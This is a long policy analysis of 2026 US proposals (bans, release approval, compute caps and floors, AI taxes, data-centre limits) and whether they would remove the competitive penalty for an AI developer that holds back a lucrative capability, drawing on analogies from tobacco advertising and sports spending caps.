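The clearest exception is a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. It would also make developers suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements. Companies that violated the law could be broken up and their executives could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

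The ban on superintelligence in Sanders's bill would leave current revenue alone, because nobody sells superintelligence yet. It could still calm a race, because superintelligence is much of what developers and investors are competing for. The bill's suspension would work faster, by stopping money from turning into better models. A developer that had already neglected coding would stop falling further behind, but B would keep earning more than A during the suspension and could spend its savings as soon as it ended.

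### Amodei's proposal for blocking releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a position between these extremes, with models regulated somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He explained that Anthropic had previously backed transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the risks are visible enough to justify stricter regulation.

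Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a licensed private organisation. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, since a government could use this power to punish a company it disliked.

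The list doesn't include coding, but two of the four risks, cyberattacks and automated research, depend heavily on coding. A strict regulator might therefore hold back the most lucrative models. In that case, A would lose little by having gone slowly, at least until B made its model safe enough to pass.

The main uncertainty is how long that would take. If blocking dangerous requests were enough, B might be selling its coding model within weeks, and the race would continue with a delay and added safety costs. If no safeguard were good enough for, say, a model that could run its own research, B might wait for years. The proposal's effect on the penalty would therefore depend on whoever decides what counts as "unacceptable" risk.

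A law that blocked only release would also let B use the model internally. Amodei would have testers look for automated research, but the power he describes concerns deployment. The FRONTIER Act goes further, because an emergency order could also stop internal use and development. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Amodei's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By December, Trahan was proposing a power to pause models that looked much like Amodei's.

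### Would strict rules entrench the largest developers?

Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of asking for strict rules to protect its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers, and it may welcome costs that would keep a new competitor out.

The usual reply is that the laws exempt small companies, and it is a strong reply for disclosure duties. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, or about $140 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments. An earlier draft of the federal bill applied its duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

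The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would cover some younger companies. If its duties cost $10 million a year, again only an illustrative figure, that would be 3% of annual AI spending for a developer at the bottom of the "large" tier and 0.3% for one at the bottom of the top tier, which would also have to pay a verification organisation. The 3% burden would be annoying, but it is unlikely to make a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI fail. Better chips will also bring more companies over the 10^26 threshold each year, though the bill would let the government raise the thresholds to keep up.

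Industry groups make a related complaint about state laws. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. His examples included age verification laws that conflict with limits on storing personal data. He may be right about those laws, which affect thousands of consumer apps, but they are weak evidence about the effects of rules for the handful of companies that train frontier models.

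The entrenchment objection is much stronger against release approval. Large and small companies wait equally long for a decision, but an established developer can earn revenue from its older models in the meantime. A start-up whose only model is awaiting approval earns nothing, and it may fail if its investors won't wait. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting deadlines for its decisions or reviewing newcomers first.

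Exempting small companies would leave some rivals free to sell what others may not. A company could copy much of a leading model's ability by training on that model's answers, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. If a capability ban applied only above a compute threshold, customers would soon find a supplier below it. Lawmakers would have to choose between protecting small companies and applying the ban to everyone, and for a very dangerous capability they should apply it to everyone.

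Entrenchment might also make the race less intense, since two companies race far less than three in Gan's model of the commercial prize. So a rule can be bad for competition and still reduce the penalty. That is a poor reason to shut newcomers out, though, because customers would have less choice and a few companies would hold even more power.

### The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. The ban applied to every cigarette company at once and left cigarettes legal, so it resembles a limit on how companies compete more than a ban on what they sell.

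The cigarette companies had faced something like the competitive penalty, because any one of them that stopped advertising on television risked losing smokers to the others. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate committee that the industry was ready to withdraw its commercials together if Congress protected it from antitrust law. Congress passed a ban instead, so the companies no longer had to trust each other to stop advertising.

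According to Federal Trade Commission figures, the industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to about $252 million in 1971. By 1975 it had risen to $491 million, close to the 1970 level after inflation. The companies had moved their money into magazines, newspapers, billboards and promotions.

The ban on television advertising did not hurt cigarette makers' profits. *Finessing the Political System* (Mitchell and Mulherin, 1988) studied tobacco companies' share prices and concluded that their shareholders gained from the ban. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) found that competition between cigarette makers weakened afterwards and profit margins rose. A new brand has trouble winning customers if it cannot advertise on television, so this case gives the entrenchment objection some support.

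Part of the gain may have come from the loss of anti-smoking messages, which probably helped sales. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials had also had to give airtime to these messages, and most of them disappeared along with the commercials.

The precedent supports the claim that a ban can remove the penalty for holding back alone. It is much weaker evidence that developers would welcome one. If cigarette commercials mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, the companies lost little by giving them up together and saved the money they had spent on them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is the case where β is nearly as large as α, so a joint sacrifice hardly lowers anyone's profit.

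Coding is different because customers pay for it and would not simply spend the same money on another AI product. If a ban made every developer stop selling it, they would all lose revenue, so they would have a much better reason than the cigarette companies had to fight the ban or lobby for an exception.

The more useful lesson for AI is probably that cigarette companies took only a few years to move their advertising money into other media. A developer that lost its coding business would still have its researchers and chips, and it would move them to work the law did not cover. A ban on one capability could therefore remove the penalty for giving up that capability but leave developers competing just as hard over the next one.

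### Prospects after the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many of them campaigned on AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

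The Democrats' majorities are large but not large enough to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who can veto bills until January 2029, has opposed binding safety rules and in September chose a voluntary accord with six companies. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats hold, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they hold.

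The administration has fought such rules even when Republicans proposed them. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents, roughly what California already requires. It passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the White House will not accept a disclosure law, it is unlikely to sign a law that takes lucrative products off the market.

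Democrats also disagree about what they want. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists proposals that range from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies like the one banks need. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. An audit would work like approval only if the law also let somebody act on a bad result. Trahan has drafted a separate bill that would make developers liable when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. Liability would at least make a dangerous capability less profitable for every developer that sold it, in proportion to the harm it did.

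The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing among the serious bills because it began with authors from both parties, but it may lose that advantage. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on to the November changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A version with enough Republican support would probably keep the audits and incident reports, but might have to give up the broader power to pause models or the protection for stronger state laws.

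Tighter AI rules would be a surprise, but public opinion and the developers' own statements make them possible. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and the National Law Review suggests that the election result could make Republicans reconsider. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again asked for tighter rules, according to Grande (2026). A new cross-party House caucus with more than two dozen members plans to help write AI bills. Another serious accident could change votes faster than any of these developments.

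States may act first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states. Trahan reports that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act and that lawmakers in Massachusetts are asking how far they can go. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill. If the states copy one another, most of the new laws will require safety plans, audits and incident reports.

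The same kind of law is the most likely outcome in Washington before the 2028 election. A federal power to pause dangerous models is possible, and if its trigger were broad enough, it could sometimes protect a developer that had held back. A ban on a capability that now earns developers a lot of money looks very unlikely. Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, but even its permanent ban covers only a technology that nobody sells yet.

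## Would caps, quotas or taxes on compute remove the penalty?

A rule on compute limits developers' resources without restricting what they build. An auditor can count chip-hours without judging what a model is good at, so the law doesn't have to define coding. But in the two-developer model, where A gives up a lucrative capability and B does not, only an absolute cap that both can afford gave them equal compute. A proportional tax did not change their relative compute, and most of the 2026 proposals from American groups and politicians are proportional.

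### Four ways to slow American developers

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, about a week after the employees' statement on pacing. It offers the government four options for reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The group spent "the better part of a week" on the plan and calls its proposals tentative.

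The simplest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for its own use. The government could enforce it by requiring developers to use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference). The group treats the pause as a stopgap and acknowledges two loopholes. Companies could generate training data in advance and store it until the pause ended, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

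Training could resume under two minimum compute allocations. An external-inference floor would reserve at least 70% of a developer's compute for outside customers, and a second floor would reserve at least 25% for safety research that the developer publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with deep access to the company would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose. Developers would also have to stop buying AI-generated data from outside and training on customers' data, since a cooperating customer could otherwise do their research for them.

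Because companies must publish their safety research, auditors don't have to separate it from capability research, which the group thinks a regulator could rarely do. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But the more a company has to publish, the less willing it will be to test its secret production code, which may make the safety research less useful. The group would therefore set the floor at about 5% at first, allow some redactions, and raise the floor once the system worked. It still expects some capability gains to leak out of the safety research, and in its modelling the leak is worth another 5% of compute, which doubles the capability share.

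Another option is to allow only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier to do or assist with AI research. Auditors would look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Testing and safety work might be exempt, though companies could exploit the exemptions. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so the choice of end date would greatly affect when the model could be used.

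In the long run, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the existential risk a company was running, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, the cap is roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If all three operated at that limit for 17 months, the total risk would be about 40%, which the group contrasts with 75% at full speed. It acknowledges that 1% a month is enormous by the standards of aviation.

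Unlike a fixed percentage of compute, a risk ceiling would let a developer advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety. But the ceiling depends on people's judgement. The group warns that companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, and that a monthly limit gives little reason to do long-term safety research.

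The group recommends choosing either the floors or the nine-month rule and moving to a risk ceiling later. It would pace aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering; its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it suggests trials, especially of a safety floor between 5% and 20%. IFP, a think tank, proposes a similar trigger: if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers or making the research safer.

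### When customers earn a developer the right to do research

Under a 70% external-inference floor, a developer can use at most three sevenths as much compute for everything else as it uses to serve customers. Adding the 25% safety floor limits capability research to one fourteenth of the compute that serves customers. If B runs 1,000 chips for customers and A runs 640, B may use about 71 chips for capability research and A about 46. A has 64% of B's research compute, the same as it would with no rule.

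The floors could even tighten the link between sales and research, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a claim by the AI Futures Project. At present, a developer with few customers can still do a lot of research if investors pay for it, as they did for Anthropic in 2025. Under the floors, the developer would also need to run 14 chips for customers and five for published safety work for every extra chip of capability research. An investor who wanted to keep A level with B would therefore have to pay for 20 chips instead of one, less whatever the new customers paid.

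Coding may matter more under such a rule. A coding agent can work for hours on one request, so it uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers a question. If A neglected coding, it would lose coding revenue and much of the customer usage that entitles it to do research. While demand exceeds supply, A could use the idle chips to serve other customers, but it might have to charge them less.

However, the floor counts compute rather than revenue, so A could give its models away to universities or sell them below cost and still count the chips used to run them. This would be expensive for Anthropic but much easier for Google, which already puts AI-written answers in its search results and pays for them with advertising. If those answers counted as external inference, Google could earn a large research allowance without selling any AI. The floor also gives every developer a reason to serve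 customers wastefully, because a more efficient model uses fewer chips per customer and so earns the developer a smaller allowance.

Two details of the proposal would make A's penalty somewhat smaller than you would estimate from the chip counts, though neither would replace the missing research compute. The ban on training on customer data would stop B from learning from its coding customers how programmers work and where its model fails. B would also have to publish the results of research that used five times as much compute as its private capability work, and A could learn from whatever those results revealed.

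The AI Futures Project set out to slow the frontier, not to make rivals equal. Cutting capability research from well over half of a developer's compute to 5% would slow A and B enormously, and a regulator worried about extinction may not care which of them is ahead. The floors are therefore reasonable as a safety measure, but they don't help a developer deciding whether to neglect coding, since that developer would still fall behind. The group claims that a compute-based slowdown would treat all frontier companies equally, but applying the same percentage to each would leave companies with more compute more chips for capability research.

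The nine-month rule would affect a different part of the penalty, the advantage a developer gets from using its own model for research. Today, a developer with a strong coding model can use it to speed up its research before anyone outside has seen the model. Under the rule, B would probably sell a model for months before its own researchers could use it, so A could buy the same help if B agreed to sell it. Developers' terms of service often forbid customers to build competing models, so a government that wanted to reduce the penalty would have to override those terms. The rule would not affect customer revenue, so most of the gap would remain.

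A risk ceiling would come closer to removing the penalty, because it sets the same maximum for rich and poor companies. If B's faster research was riskier, B would reach the ceiling first and could not pay to exceed it. But B could spend its extra revenue on monitoring and security to lower its assessed risk, and then continue. Whether A caught up would depend on how much risk that spending could remove.

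### An absolute cap and how it would erode

A government could instead cap every developer's compute for training and research at the same amount. In the example above, a cap of 46 chips each would put A and B level. B would still have more customers and money, but it could not use them to increase its research compute.

The cap should cover compute used for research but not compute used to serve customers. A cap on all compute would force successful developers to turn customers away, so they would oppose it more strongly. But the line between research and service is already blurred. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that rules based on training compute may become less effective if developers improve results by letting finished models compute for longer. B could spend its extra revenue this way to offer better answers from an equally well-trained model.

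It would be hard to choose a level for the cap that suited companies of different sizes. A cap that Anthropic could just reach in 2026 would be very low for Google, whose shareholders would object to keeping chips they had paid for out of research, while a cap high enough to be comfortable for Google would not constrain anyone else. The largest companies would surely ask the government to raise the cap every year to keep up with the industry, and if it did, the cap might soon be too high to constrain anyone but them.

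B could also split its research between two subsidiaries and claim two allowances. To prevent this, a regulator would have to treat all companies under common control as one, as tax authorities often do. Partial ownership is harder to handle. Google, for example, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. If the two shared one allowance, each would have less than a rival with no such ties. If each had its own, other companies could copy the arrangement by funding a research firm without taking control of it.

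A developer could also avoid a badly drafted cap by renting compute. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so a limit on owning chips would hardly affect it. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) addresses the same problem for a tax. It describes a technology company that owns no data centre but guarantees, before construction begins, that it will lease the whole building for years. Its rules for the largest companies would take into account who uses and finances a data centre as well as who owns it. These rules could apply to a business with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, or to a data centre that sells over half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. A cap would need similar rules, and it would also have to cover the developer's computing abroad.

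More efficient algorithms would weaken even a cap that nobody evaded. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a fixed number of chips could do as much after a year as 2.8 times as many could have done at the start. The regulator could lower the cap to compensate, but would have to know how fast each company's secret methods were improving.

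### What happened when sports limited spending

Formula One introduced an absolute spending cap in 2021. Each team could spend up to $145 million that year, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, with adjustments for inflation and extra races. Before the cap, Mercedes and Ferrari were estimated to spend more than $400 million a year. The cap excluded drivers' salaries, the three highest-paid employees, marketing and engines, so rich teams could still outspend poor ones on those.

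Formula 1 racing became closer under the cost cap, but it took a few years. Mercedes won every constructors' championship from 2014 to 2021. Red Bull won the next two, and in 2023, the cap's third season, it won 21 of 22 races. In 2024, four teams won at least four races each. McLaren took the constructors' title that year, its first since 1998, and won it again in 2025.

Formula One's cap was only partly responsible for the improvement. New technical rules in 2022 also made every team design a new car. In addition, Formula One rations wind-tunnel time and computer simulation, and since 2022 the champion has received only 70% of the standard amount while the tenth-placed team has received 115%. This sliding scale is much more like a handicap than a cap. An AI version would give the leading developer less research compute than its rivals. That would more than remove the penalty for A, but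 it's hard to imagine a leading company accepting it.

The Mercedes Formula One team's after-tax profit rose from about £13 million in 2020 to about £69 million in 2021, because the spending cap meant it could no longer spend everything it earned on making its cars faster. AI investors who want profits soon might welcome a cap on compute for the same reason.

Formula 1's cost cap was difficult to enforce even with only ten teams. Red Bull exceeded the 2021 cap by 1.6%. It was fined $7 million and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing, but its driver kept the 2021 title. Teams also had sister companies that did engineering for other customers, and in 2023 the governing body tightened its rules to stop them from using ideas from that work on their cars without counting the cost under the cap. AI developers' subsidiaries would be much harder to monitor, because companies can quickly transfer model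 weights or a better training method to each other.

European football tied its limit to revenue instead. Under the break-even rule that UEFA began to enforce in the early 2010s, clubs in its competitions could spend roughly what they earned, and owners could cover only limited losses. According to UEFA, top-division clubs went from a combined loss of about €1.7 billion in 2011 to a profit of about €600 million in 2017. The rule seems to have stopped clubs from ruining themselves financially.

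Financial Fair Play did not bring football clubs closer together. In *The Unintended Consequence of Financial Fair Play* (2019), Plumley, Ramchandani and Wilson compared five leagues before and after the rule and found that competitive balance declined significantly in England, Spain and Germany, though not in France or Italy. Growing television and Champions League income probably explains part of this, because it made the richest clubs richer at about the same time. But the rule also let big clubs spend more because they earned more, while a smaller club could no longer ask a wealthy owner to pay for better players before its income had grown.

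The external-inference floor would put a cautious developer in much the same position as that smaller club, although an AI investor could still pay for free usage, while football owners could not buy success so directly. Qatar, which owned Paris Saint-Germain, tried to get around this limit through a huge sponsorship deal between the club and Qatar's tourism authority. The club counted the deal as revenue, but UEFA decided in 2014 that it was worth far less. Auditors of an inference floor would have to judge similar deals whenever an investor or chip supplier bought large amounts of a developer's AI.

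AI differs from football and racing in that a developer loses nothing if its rivals fail. Football clubs and racing teams need opponents, and a league in which one team always wins loses viewers.

### Taxes on AI

Politicians have proposed AI taxes mainly to pay for the damage they expect from AI, especially unemployment. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including taxes on chips, data-centre receipts, layoffs and tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, so a higher tax on profits would not affect them for now.

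*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describe the leading proposals. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal is the most clearly progressive, because the largest data-centre operators would pay the most, according to *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* (Particle.news).

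| Proposer | Tax | Purpose | Structure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more; rises with unemployment | Public jobs | Proportional among large companies | Osmonbekov |
| Dario Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | Redistribution | Proportional | Osmonbekov |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | One-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares | A public wealth fund | Proportional | Osmonbekov |
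| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data centres' gross revenue, rate undecided | Help for workers and communities | Higher rate for the largest cloud companies' data centres | Mayer Brown |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in data centres above 1 megawatt | Housing, public land, clean-up of waste | Proportional to electricity | Leddy |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Data centres' energy use | Health care, education, worker protection | Progressive | Particle.news |

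Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, is the most detailed proposal for taxing AI companies themselves. Its base rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, counting people who have given up looking for work. In a New York Times interview that appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the tax uses the higher of two amounts so that companies cannot avoid it by redefining a token. At 3%, Anthropic would have owed about $500 million on its third-quarter revenue.

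The tax base could matter more than the tax rate. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens companies sell, while PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, refers to tokens processed, with some research uses exempt. A tax on all tokens processed would also raise B's cost of using its coding model on its own research. A tax on sales alone would make internal use relatively cheaper, and internal use worries safety researchers most.

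A tax of a fixed amount per token would be worse for A than either version. Whatever the rate, a developer that sold cheap tokens for customer support would lose a larger share of its revenue than one that sold expensive tokens for coding. Tom Steyer proposed such a tax while running for governor of California, at a fraction of a cent per token, according to Gadget Review's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*. The rate would have to be well below a hundredth of a cent, which comes to $100 per million tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 when it launched in 2025.

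Even a tax on revenue can hurt the weaker developer more, because it is charged regardless of costs. A 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and nearly a third of the profit of one with a 10% margin. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that under Wyden's plan, even a low single-digit rate could push a data centre's total taxes above 100% of its profits in some places. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes the tax, and its claim can't yet be tested because the draft doesn't set a rate.

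Wyden's higher rate would do little for A, although it looks progressive. It applies to data centres that the largest cloud companies use, and those companies supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. If suppliers passed the tax on, A and B would pay the same extra percentage for their compute. Senator Ruben Gallego's version would also be proportional, because it would charge every data centre 10% of gross revenue. Ten percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $900 million.

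The companies would pay Sanders's tax in shares and keep their cash. The tax would halve existing shareholders' stakes and make the government a very large owner. That might deter new investors from all three companies, while Google and Meta, which the proposal leaves out, continued as before. How the government used its votes could then affect the penalty more than the tax itself.

To remove the penalty, a tax would have to fall on the lucrative capability. If the government took half of all coding revenue and left other AI revenue alone, A's compute in the two-developer model would rise from 0.64 to 0.79 of B's. Nobody has proposed such a tax, and it would bring back the problem of defining coding. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood instead recommend taxing tokens only when the final consumer buys them and exempting sales between businesses.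 This is a sound way to raise money without discouraging investment, but most coding customers are businesses, so most of B's coding revenue would go untaxed.

The main objection in Congress is that a tax would slow American AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Roll Call that development would then move elsewhere (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). At the proposed rates of 2% or 3%, the slowdown would be slight, given that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in a single quarter. The tax also wouldn't help a cautious developer, because every developer would pay the same rate.

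Some form of data-centre tax now has a real chance. Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee in January. Mayer Brown thinks a separate bill is unlikely to pass, but that Congress could add data-centre provisions to a law it has to pass anyway, such as one funding the highway programme, which needs more than $100 billion in new revenue. Removing existing tax breaks would be easiest to enact, since Republican senators have introduced bills on those too. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports an estimate that ending one of them, immediate write-offs for AI data centres, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, or 0.4% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026.

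### Limits on data centres

Voters have gone further than Congress, supporting limits on data-centre development in 52 of 53 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count that Akin cites. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that Sanders responded by calling for a national moratorium.

A shortage of data centres would slow every developer, but the existing ones would not be divided fairly, because prices would rise and B, with more revenue, would outbid A. If each spent the same fraction of its revenue, the ratio of A's compute to B's would be the same as under a proportional tax. Developers that had reserved capacity early would gain most. Anthropic, which has large orders for chips and servers, might privately prefer a moratorium to a cap, provided that its suppliers could still finish the buildings.

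The one large bill to pass the Senate could well increase supply, because it would speed up approval of power plants and transmission lines. It would also make data centres above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of connecting them to the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. President Trump has praised the bill. He has also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, without giving details, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

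Salinas's electricity tax is small compared with the price of chips. On the 1.9 gigawatts of compute OpenAI had in 2025, the tax would come to about $166 million a year, less than 1% of the company's annualized revenue at the time.

### What legal authority a cap would need

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already order developers to slow down with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its options may need an act of Congress. A commenter on its post replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability limits, so the president would have to stretch an emergency law.

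The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions in response to a foreign threat, would be a poor legal basis for telling an American company how to divide its own chips between customers and research. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

The Defense Production Act fits better, since it allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It is mostly a tool for making factories produce more, as the commenter says, but during the Korean War the government also used it to restrict civilian use of metals such as copper and aluminium so that more was left for weapons. To use it against AI research, a president would have to argue that slowing the research served national defence. The act also restricts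 control over civilian markets unless the material is scarce and essential to defence. President Biden used the act in 2023 only to make developers report on very large training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A court would probably be sceptical of a permanent cap on this basis, though a short emergency order might expire before the court ruled.

A lasting cap or floor therefore needs a new statute. Even the FRONTIER Act would not give anyone power over how a company divides its compute. Congress would have to define research compute, specify which affiliates' compute is counted together, and give auditors a right of entry that a company cannot withdraw, as bank examiners have. Developers have so far given outside evaluators access voluntarily, so a company could end it when an audit threatened its training plans.

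The same commenter estimates four to six years from the first draft to an enforceable rule, including one to two years of public consultation by the agency. Another reader objected that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic. Either pace is plausible, depending on whether a disaster comes first. Congress could also shorten the wait by writing the percentages into the statute and letting the agency issue temporary rules. If the federal government did nothing, the AI Futures Project thinks state governments might be able to enforce some of its options, though a state would have trouble auditing compute in other states.

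Under the budget reconciliation procedure, a tax bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which Democrats will have. The procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so an outright cap or an inference floor would probably need 60 votes.

Congress might get around that with a very high tax on research compute above a fixed amount. B could then buy more than A only at a very high price, so the tax would work much like an absolute cap. But a tax so high that nobody paid it would raise no money, and opponents would argue that it did not belong in a budget bill. A rate low enough to raise money would let B keep some of its lead. Either version would still need President Trump's signature.

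## Can national rules hold if developers abroad are not bound?

A ban or cap enacted by Congress would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but Congress has no power over what Alibaba or DeepSeek build in China. If American developers all gave up coding, they would stay level with each other but fall behind foreign developers that kept it. In the two-developer model, two American developers would each settle at 0.64 of the compute of an equally large foreign developer that kept coding. If that developer also won every customer they turned away, each would settle at 0.33.

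Those figures are for a foreign developer that starts out equal. Chinese developers are still behind, so a US-only rule could work until they catch up.

Investors might react before customers do, because they pay for expected growth. But since January 2025, American rules have restricted investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. Much of the money would therefore have to go to developers in Europe or the Gulf, or leave AI.

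### Foreign sellers, open models and companies that leave

National rules can most easily reach foreign companies that keep their models closed, because those companies need paying customers. A US law could ban anyone from selling a coding model in the United States, just as the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe.

Sales in other countries are harder to regulate. If the law stopped American developers from selling coding models anywhere, Chinese companies could take their customers in India or Brazil. If it covered only sales in the United States, American developers could keep those customers, but one that gave up coding everywhere would still fall behind those that sold it abroad. Suppose coding brings in 20% of revenue and half of that comes from other countries. A developer that gave up coding everywhere would end up with 79% of the compute of one that kept selling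 it abroad. Congress would have to choose between protecting cautious developers from other American companies and protecting American companies from foreign ones.

An open model may have no seller for a national rule to restrict. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), any business can download them and run the model on its own servers. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, but it would have great trouble finding private copies. If Congress banned only closed models from coding, many customers would switch to open ones, and the American developers would lose the revenue anyway.

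However, this loss strengthens the flywheel abroad much less. Someone who runs a downloaded model pays for chips and electricity, and the model's developer may earn nothing. The American developers' revenue would fall without a matching rise in their foreign competitor's, so they would end up with closer to 0.64 times its compute than 0.33 times.

An American developer could also try to escape the rule by moving abroad, as software companies have done before. In the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, RSA, a leading American supplier, set up an Australian subsidiary whose programmers wrote products that the American rules did not cover. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in January 2000, after years of complaints that foreign customers were buying encryption elsewhere.

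Frontier AI would be harder to move abroad than RSA's work, which needed only a few good programmers in Australia. Anthropic needs vast numbers of chips, and it could not move the data centres that house them. It could copy its model weights abroad in hours, but the US government could require a licence for that. The Biden administration issued a rule requiring one for the most capable closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

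Companies are more likely to move future data centres abroad than existing ones. A company facing a heavy American tax might build its next data centre in the United Arab Emirates. A cap could cover that data centre if the law counted the compute that American companies and their affiliates use anywhere in the world. Founders and researchers could still leave to start a new company, but they would need chips, and American companies design most of the best ones.

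### How much time a US-only rule would have

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American developers halted, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy. The group gives no calculation for either figure.

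A slowdown leaves more room than a halt. To illustrate this, suppose that the lead is six months and that Chinese developers get 81% of their progress from copying, the share Gan assumes for a follower. Suppose also that the copied part shrinks in proportion to the lead. As a fraction of full American speed, Chinese progress is then

v = 0.19 + 0.135 × g

where g is the lead, in months of full-speed progress.

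| Speed of American developers | What happens to the six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Full speed | It stays at 6 months |
| Half speed | It shrinks towards 2.3 months |
| Quarter speed | It shrinks towards 0.4 months |
| One-tenth speed | It is gone after 17 months |
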